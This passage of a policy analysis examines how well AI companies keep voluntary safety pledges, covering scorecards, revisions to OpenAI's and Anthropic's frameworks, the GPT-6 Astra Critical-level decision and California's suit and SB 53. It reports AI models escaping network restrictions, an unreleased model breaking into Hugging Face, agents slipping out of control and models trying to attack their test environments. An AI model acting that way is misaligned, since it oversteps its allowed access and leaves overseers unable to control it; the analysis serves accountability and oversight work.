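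| Promise | What a lack of public evidence could mean |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on each significant release | The company has broken the promise or is late |
| Red-team a model before release | It did no testing, or it tested and published nothing |
| Guard unreleased model weights | It guards them badly, or it keeps its methods secret to protect them |

Salesforce disclosed 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because its documents did not show whether the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. The zero could mean that Salesforce neglected those subjects, or that it tested for all of them and did not say so.

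Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. They still think it fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. That is a fair way to measure openness, but it would be wrong to subtract the average score from 100% and conclude that companies broke 47% of their promises, because a company can keep a promise without publishing evidence of it.

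A mark can also make a company's conduct look better than it is. Meta earned the mark for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to give credit for a helpful step even where the company was doing something that worked against it. They also doubt whether promises this vague are meaningful.

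The scoring also does not account for the scope clauses. For indicators about a model, the team judged each company on its flagship at the end of 2024. Salesforce's was XGen, which it had released before it signed in September 2023. The version Salesforce signed covered only models more powerful than the company's best existing one, so it did not apply to XGen. Salesforce may deserve criticism for documenting XGen poorly, but that does not show it broke a promise about later models.

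### Marks awarded by default

The highest average, 92.2%, was for the promise to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Half of the 16 companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, so the promise did not apply to them. The team still gave them full marks, which raised the average.

The paper gives an average of 83.9% for the eight companies to which the promise did apply. Their published marks total 27 out of 32, or 84.4%. Amazon's mark for audio was another default, since its flagship produced no audio. Without it, the total is 26 out of 31, or 83.9%. Six of the eight companies earned every mark, Stability AI missed one, and Apple earned none, so scores on this promise were high even without the defaults.

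The paper's most striking finding, on the security of model weights, depends much more on a default. The abstract gives an average of 17%, but the body of the conference version gives 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets all three points for weight security in the published marks because, to the team's knowledge, it does not develop frontier models.

| Treatment of Palantir | Marks earned | Average |
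|---|---|---|
| Full marks by default, as published | 11 of 48 | 22.9% |
| No marks | 8 of 48 | 16.7% |
| Left out | 8 of 45 | 17.8% |

The published marks average 22.9%, and the abstract's figure of 17% is correct only if Palantir scores zero. The abstract also counts 11 companies with no marks for weight security, but the published scores show ten. The team probably changed Palantir's marks late and did not update every figure. The text still gives Palantir an overall score of 36.7%, three marks below the total of its published scores.

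Most readers would want to know how much companies have shown about protecting their weights. Palantir has no weights to protect, so it should not count as a success or a failure. Leaving it out gives 17.8%, which is a better answer than either average. The abstract's average is the closer of the two, even though its arithmetic does not match the published marks.

To address these difficulties, Wang and colleagues recommend specific goals and evidence, public reports that outsiders can verify, and promises aimed at companies whose business they fit. A firm that builds no models, for example, would not be asked to guard model weights. The White House did something similar in a 2024 pledge on sexual abuse images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different services.

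Better checks would also help lawmakers. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Transformer reports that several people said voluntary commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies. Policymakers can learn little from these prototypes if nobody can tell how well they worked.

### The AI Safety Index

Wang and colleagues' scores stop at the end of 2024, and the companies have since replaced the models those scores describe. A newer comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that seeks to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. The experts used 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and the quality of the companies' safety frameworks. The evidence came from public material and a voluntary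 survey of the companies.

The table lists the results beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), with scores on a scale where 4.0 is an A. The last column shows which companies accepted the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes |
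| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes, as Google |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Yes, as Zhipu |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Yes |

Of the eight companies graded both times, only Meta improved, but some of the changes were tiny. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03 and crossed a grade boundary. The test also changed between editions, with the number of indicators for current harms rising from seven to nine. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss for these reasons.

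Unlike Wang and colleagues, the index's experts grade companies against their own view of good practice, not against what each company promised, so a company could keep every clause of a weak pledge and still deserve an F. DeepSeek did not sign the commitments at Seoul, so its F does not mean it broke them. Some reviewers marked Anthropic down for "questionable military engagements", which its safety framework might not forbid.

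The method is also harder to check. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades but keeps the individual ones confidential. Readers cannot see how much the seven experts disagreed, or recalculate the results without a grade they think unfair. The institute openly wants to pressure companies through their reputations, and one of its experts, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". That does not make the grades wrong, but it is a reason to look at the evidence behind them.

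The written findings are more useful than the grades to someone reading pledges. The reviewers found that the newer safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. At Google DeepMind, for example, it remains unclear which internal body could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. The reviewers also found that four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

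### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is unusually easy to check because it had a deadline and required publication. A framework that nobody outside the company can find has not been published in any useful sense, so a lack of public evidence is very close to proof of a breach.

Seven of the nine companies in the index signed at Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks, whatever their quality. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai had published none by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The index's researchers could have missed a document, but Z.ai seems to have had a chance to point one out, because NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* does not list it among the four companies that left the institute's survey unanswered.

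Mistral's position is less clear. The institute urged it to publish a "full" safety framework, which leaves open whether it had published part of one. Mistral did not answer the survey. When the news agency AFP asked about its last place, Mistral said the index was not suited to its way of developing models, which it releases for anyone to download and modify.

This complaint is reasonable for some indicators. A company that gives away its weights has less control over how people use them, and a test designed for companies that run models on their own servers may be unfair to it. But the complaint doesn't explain a missing framework, because such a company can still describe the dangers it tests for before release. Either company might also argue that its models were never advanced enough to count as frontier models. But both had signed a promise about frontier models, and a company can publish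 a plan for such models before it has one.

The grades on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard for safety frameworks don't show whether a company kept its promise. Z.ai received a D-, DeepSeek an F and xAI a D. Z.ai scored higher than DeepSeek, even though Z.ai had promised to publish a framework and DeepSeek had not. xAI had made the same promise and kept it, but with a document that the reviewers thought poor.

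### Was Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late?

A company may also publish what it promised, but later than its critics expect. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release "experimental", and published no safety report that day. It published a short report in mid-April and a fuller version at the end of the month.

In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Google had earlier said that it considered the March version experimental and would publish a report when the model became generally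 available.

The two sides were partly arguing about what counts as a release. By the lawmakers' definition, the model was released on 25 March, when people could first use it, and the report was three weeks late. Google did not declare the model generally available until June, so by its definition the report came about two months early. The lawmakers' definition suits a safety promise better. A model can cause the same harm whether or not its maker calls it experimental, and if the label postponed the duty to report, a company could delay its report for a year by keeping the label on a widely used model.

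Even on that definition, Google did not clearly break any clause. The Seoul signatories promised public transparency about how they were carrying out their commitments, except where details would increase risk or were commercially sensitive, but they set no deadline. The 2023 White House promise to publish reports has no deadline either, and Google did publish. The lawmakers asked Google to commit to a timetable for future reports, which suggests that they too had noticed the lack of deadlines.

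Their complaint still had merit, because people used the model for the first three weeks without the report, and outside experts could not question the testing until the model was already in wide use. One extra phrase in the pledge, such as "on or before the first day of public access", would have settled whether Google was late. Google's reply about testing did not settle it, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still publish the results late.

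### Whether the pledge made a difference

Neither Wang and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute can show whether companies behaved differently because they had made a pledge. FedScoop observed that many of the White House commitments concerned matters the companies were probably working on already, so some marks may reflect work that began before the pledge. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% in Wang and colleagues' scores, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. But the July group may have been more careful, or had more staff to write documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's existing practices matched the commitments better.

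Answering the question requires a comparison with companies that made no pledge. Andrew King and Michael Lenox made one for the American chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport, but the association had no strong penalties for those that ignored them.

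King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must by law report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and industry. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. Companies whose plants were dirtier than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, perhaps because some hoped membership would protect their reputation. Emissions fell across the industry in those years. A member could truthfully have cited its own falling emissions as evidence that the programme worked, but that evidence was not enough without a comparison with non-members.

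The study has limits. Factories supplied their own figures, and the register did not cover some of the programme's aims, such as preventing accidents or dealing openly with neighbours. Members may have passed better methods on to non-members, which would make the programme look less useful than it was. Because companies chose whether to join, King and Lenox could not fully separate the effect of membership from other differences between members and non-members. They also studied the early version of Responsible Care, before the association required members to have outsiders certify their management systems.

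Their result puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats a signature as evidence of improvement. It doesn't prove that AI pledges are useless, because some of them contain a specific prohibition that an outsider could catch a company breaking, whereas the chemical companies had promised to manage many things better. Repeating the study for AI would be difficult. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law made both report the same figures, but Wang and colleagues had to rely on whatever each company chose to publish. The White House commitments also had only 16 signatories, including most of the leading American developers, so few similar companies remain to compare them with.

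## 2025 to 2026: amended promises and thresholds that were reached

A company can amend its pledge several times a year, so readers need a way to see what each version changed. The changelog in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

### Comparing two versions

Everyone could see that Google had deleted its list of refused uses. Most amendments are smaller, and a company announcing a new version has little reason to dwell on what it has weakened. To find those changes, a reader can split both versions into clauses, pair each old clause with its closest counterpart in the new text, and give it one of five marks:

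- Kept: the clause rules out the same acts as before, even if the company has reworded it.
- Narrowed: it rules out fewer acts.
- Widened: it rules out more acts.
- Moved: the company has put it in another part of the text or in another document.
- Deleted: it has no counterpart.

Suppose the restaurant that never uses peanuts reprints its menu. If the sentence now reads "We never use peanuts in our main dishes", the restaurant has narrowed the promise, because a dessert could contain them. If the restaurant moves the sentence from the menu to the staff handbook, guests can no longer see it.

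A new clause has no counterpart in the earlier version, so the reader should check it against the rest of the text. The restaurant could keep the peanut sentence word for word but add, "We may adjust our kitchen rules when other restaurants do." The peanut sentence would then forbid less than before.

The source of the old version also matters, because an archive's plain-text copy may lack parts of the pledge. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* warns that its copy may omit footnotes and tables. Anthropic put its rule about rival models in a footnote in 2023, and OpenAI put its instruction to halt development in a table in 2025.

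### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2 of the document the company first published in December 2023. The table compares some of the main clauses.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The same | Kept |
| When to test | At each doubling of effective compute | Before release, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it | Narrowed |
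| Outside checks | Qualified third parties will audit evaluations and safeguards | Third parties will test if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testing is available | Narrowed |
| Proof that safeguards work | Run the ability tests again with safeguards on | Assess each safeguard separately | Widened |
| Persuasion | A threshold that could stop a release | Other company policies | Moved, without the threshold |
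| Nuclear and radiological weapons | A threshold that could stop a release | A list of research topics | Moved, without the threshold |

OpenAI gave reasons for several of these changes. It wrote that advances in reasoning could give models new abilities with less training, which makes computing power a poorer guide to when a model needs testing. It also called its old way of checking safeguards "flawed". It removed persuasion because the framework now covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

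For persuasion, OpenAI pointed instead to its usage policies and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. These may restrain people who want to use its models for propaganda, but under the framework no persuasion test result now stops a release. Readers following persuasion also have to compare versions of the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised it around five values on 29 October 2026.

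### The clause about rivals

Version 2 also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the short form of this clause, in which OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the framework itself, OpenAI can do so only if it:

1. has rigorously confirmed that a rival has developed or released a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards;
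2. judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
3. publicly acknowledges the change;
4. keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The announcement OpenAI published with the framework mentions only a rival that "releases" a system. The framework also covers a rival that has only developed one, so the escape clause is wider than the announcement suggests.

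The conditions rule out some tempting acts, such as quietly switching off a filter because a competitor has none. But they allow a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 25% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the second condition could prevent this, and OpenAI could argue that anyone with bad intentions would use the rival's model instead. OpenAI decides whether that argument is good, which depends on whether the rival's model is just as cheap and easy to obtain.

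A rival's release doesn't change which models count as dangerous. For example, OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so newer models from competitors don't raise the threshold. Those models can affect only what OpenAI must do once its own model crosses it.

The first condition may be the hardest to meet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had to make safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company in that position can "rigorously confirm" little about a rival's safeguards, at least without the rival's help.

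Another passage could give OpenAI an easier way to lower its requirements. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including dangerous models that competitors have released. This passage doesn't include any of the four conditions, so a rival's careless release could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without any formal adjustment or public notice. The better reading is that OpenAI must still follow the detailed clause to lower its requirements, but the framework doesn't explain how the two passages fit together.

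### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

In 2023 Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind its ability to build models. Version 3.0 of the policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

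Suppose Anthropic is training a model and its safeguards will not be ready in time. The 2023 wording did not allow it to continue training. The new terms allow it to continue if a rival is level with it or ahead. If the nearest rival is two months behind, whether Anthropic may continue depends on whether two months is a "significant" lead, and Anthropic may not know what its rivals have yet to release. The promise to pause regardless of what competitors do is therefore marked "deleted", and the general idea of pausing is marked "narrowed".

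The new headings also reflect the change. Anthropic's policy now begins with "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", and a company cannot break a recommendation to its industry in the way it can break a promise. One appendix is titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Another, "Notes on ASLs", covers the AI Safety Levels, the sets of protections around which Anthropic built its first policy.

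Anthropic's remaining binding commitments are mostly to plan, report and accept review. It keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work, and produces Risk Reports under rules about their timing, contents, publication and external review. When it announced the new version, Anthropic said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Anthropic widened one of these duties in April 2026. Version 3.2 of its policy lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of updates. Hiring a reviewer whom the trust had rejected would therefore break the policy. The roadmap is less binding, because Anthropic writes the goals and can replace them. That same month, after meeting its goal of launching certain ambitious research projects, it replaced that goal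 with more detailed goals for those projects.

None of this fully replaces the old promise. A company without a significant lead does not have to stop, even if its Risk Report describes a serious danger in detail and outside reviewers fully agree.

### Whether a lone pause helps

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to less careful developers. This argument assumes that rivals would continue and soon catch up, that they are less careful, and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its own poorly protected model increases it. The first assumption is reasonable in a close race. The last is very hard to check, and any company could believe it about itself. If every leading developer reasoned this way, none would stop, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did.

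Critics answer that a promise to pause matters most when a competitor is close behind, because that is when a company most wants to continue. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment as depending on Anthropic's own protections, regardless of who was ahead. The critics assume that Anthropic would have kept this promise even if it lost a great deal by doing so, and that its example would have influenced other companies or governments. Neither assumption is certain, and even the 2023 policy had an exception for extreme emergencies.

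Companies still paused or delayed training later that year, although Transformer had headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around network restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision set it back against competitors. Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks, though InfoCom reports that the company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

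These cases show that a leading developer can withstand a pause of a few weeks, but they do not test Anthropic's argument about an open-ended pause, which could last until someone invents the necessary safeguard.

OpenAI has since proposed getting around the problem with shared thresholds, so that companies that put safety first don't lose out to those that don't (People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Still, a shared threshold would restrain companies more reliably than separate promises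 that each depend on what other companies do.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

While that argument continued, OpenAI had to apply its framework to a model at the highest danger level, Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a general goal.

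Three passages in the April 2025 framework applied to such a model:

- A table instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for the Critical level.
- The main text requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development as well as before release.
- OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

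In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. GPT-6 Astra was a different model and played no part in the break-in, but OpenAI was preparing it for release at the time. The main events were these:

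- After the break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.
- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. Many other tasks remained paused too, but smaller-scale training went on.
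- On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- On 3 September, it began the rollout.

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra also took full control of a well-defended operating system.

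OpenAI restricted access to the full ability. A small group of testers would get it first for advanced cybersecurity work, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general version has filters and monitors that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

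### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but it did not. Its post of 1 September still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. Because OpenAI used the word "expect", outsiders can say that it predicted badly, but not that it broke a promise. The missing update mattered because version 2 describes detailed safeguards only for the High level, so when Astra arrived, the framework contained no Critical standard against which outsiders could compare OpenAI's precautions.

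Whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt is harder to judge. OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. Its best defence is that the instruction applies only until the company has "specified" suitable standards, and that it had done so by the time it rated Astra Critical. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. The instruction does not require OpenAI to publish the standards, finish implementing them or have an outsider approve them.

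A critic can reply that the August posts list precautions but do not set a standard, since they don't specify how well each precaution has to work. The posts do include some figures, such as OpenAI's aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying behaviour. But a target for alert speed does not show how much danger may remain with all the safeguards in place. The critic's argument is stronger, although the word "specified" is loose enough for OpenAI's reading to be reasonable.

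It is also unclear when the duty to halt began. If it began when Astra gained the ability, OpenAI could have been in breach before anyone knew. If it began when OpenAI reached a formal finding, the company could postpone the duty by taking longer to decide. The framework describes that finding as a "holistic judgment" and sets no deadline for it. OpenAI restarted its large training run four days before it announced the finding, and it has not published the date it reached that finding.

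The requirement for sufficient safeguards applied to both Astra's development and its release, and it leaves the decision to OpenAI's leadership. In OpenAI's published tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI has other filters behind them. Another test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the second test after the Hugging Face break-in, so a good result is weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has seen yet. The framework doesn't define a sufficient score for either test.

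The text therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI would clearly have broken it by rating Astra as Critical and continuing to train it with no new protection. The company did much more than that, slowing its work at considerable expense, and a reader may well find its decisions responsible. But a reader can conclude that OpenAI kept its promise only by accepting the company's own judgement that the safeguards were good enough.

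### What has changed since August 2026

News reports said in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's own words were "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". This commits OpenAI to a change but gives no deadline and little detail about the new contents, so almost any later edit would satisfy the promise. The existing text requires a review at least once a year, but OpenAI does not have to publish the review or change anything as a result.

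On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI wrote that documentation of this kind "should be required" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and added, "We’re working on a framework to codify these practices." That could mean a new version of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document. OpenAI already has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. Readers who find a clause missing from one should check the other before marking it as deleted.

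Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this. Even if the report is right, it doesn't establish a breach of version 2, which gives duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and a board committee but doesn't promise to keep a team of that name.

By 18 November, OpenAI was saying it had already introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company says it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

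Some of these new statements are firmer than anything in version 2. In August, for example, OpenAI said that it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Running such training unmonitored would clearly break that rule. Other statements are weaker. Version 2 makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing every release within its scope, whereas the November post says only that OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. A blog post does not amend the framework, so the stronger duty stands until a new version changes it. OpenAI could also drop the monitoring rule without changing the framework, because the rule appears only in a post.

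## 2025 to 2026: when a voluntary promise has legal force

AI companies can face liability for false claims about safety, even when no law required them to make those claims. Similarly, a restaurant that chooses to print "We never use peanuts in our kitchen" on its menu and then cooks with peanuts has misled its guests, and they or the authorities may be able to take it to court. Two newer laws go further. California requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the EU's AI Act gives some legal weight to a code that companies may choose to sign.

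### Deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is "material" and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

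Four days after the White House announced its first AI commitments in July 2023, the legal commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them. The agency had already acted against companies for falsely claiming to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

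Unlike someone applying the breach test, the FTC considers implied claims as well as express ones, and asks what overall impression an ordinary consumer would get. Suppose a company that has never tested any of its models writes "We aim to test every model" under the heading "How we keep you safe". "Aim to" makes a breach of the clause hard to prove, but the page as a whole may still be deceptive.

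Vague wording still makes a promise harder to enforce. If a company promises "appropriate" testing and does only a little, the agency has to show that consumers expected something more definite. The 2023 commentary acknowledges that verbs such as "prioritizing" leave companies leeway. As examples of promises the agency could act on, it gives testing models and reporting publicly on their abilities and limits, which are among the firmest commitments in the text.

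Safety pledges raise a further difficulty because many protect strangers rather than customers. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters may not care how its maker guards the model's weights, so a false claim about that security might not be material to that person. It could well be material to a bank choosing a supplier.

The FTC's usual remedy is an order rather than a fine. The company typically settles, agrees to stop making the false claim and accepts years of oversight. If it breaks the order, the FTC can seek financial penalties. In 2012, for example, Google paid $22.5 million over privacy assurances to users of Apple's Safari browser, which the FTC said had violated a 2011 order. Because most of the FTC's privacy cases settle, courts have had few chances to rule on what such promises mean.

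Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, thinks the White House accord of September 2026 is the kind of pledge the agency could act on. The accord's text leaves some doubt, because CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes descriptions of it as both a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", and principles are much harder to break than commitments.

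It is also uncertain whether the agency wants to bring such cases. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers in April 2026 that it would pursue deceptive claims about AI but should not become an overarching AI regulator (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Holland & Knight (2026) describe a "dual approach" in which the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about their capabilities. A false claim to have tested a model is about the company's conduct rather than the model's capabilities, so it is not obvious how the agency would treat it.

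In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on companies that steer their AI systems' answers in ways consumers would not expect. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) calls the FTC's theory of deception "fairly aggressive". The agency therefore seems to believe it has broad power over AI companies, even if safety pledges are not its priority.

### California's case against OpenAI

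US states have their own deception laws, so a company could face a state lawsuit even if the FTC is reluctant to act. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His office alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

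The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges among other things that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so a company that had never published a pledge could face it too.

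OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He also cited OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has ruled on either claim.

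The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 occasions as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation per misled user, and there were a million such users, the total would be $5 billion.

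### A law that enforces a company's own framework

Under deception law, the authorities have to show that a promise misled people. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, avoids that step. It requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bans misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework must cover catastrophic risks, such as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

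As signed in September 2025, the law's main terms were these:

- The duty to publish a framework applies to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million.
- The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and manages catastrophic risks from internal use.
- If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
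- The company must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release.
- It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation.

In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the law turns a norm into a rule by adding an "or else" and someone to impose it. It does much less to make the promises precise. For example, a company must describe its approach to internal use, but the law doesn't set the level of danger at which the company must stop using a model.

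Nolan wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's safety commitments were legally binding in California. In July she called the company's framework "a voluntary commitment" (Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Both descriptions are partly right, because a company chooses most of what its framework promises but must keep those promises while they remain in the framework.

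New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It adds a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, a state office to oversee developers, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also has a measure in this area, SB 315, so a company that edits its framework may have to check the change against several states' rules.

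### Did OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex break SB 53?

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework required for such a model. Such safeguards address the risk that the model itself might deceive its developers, sabotage research or hide what it can do.

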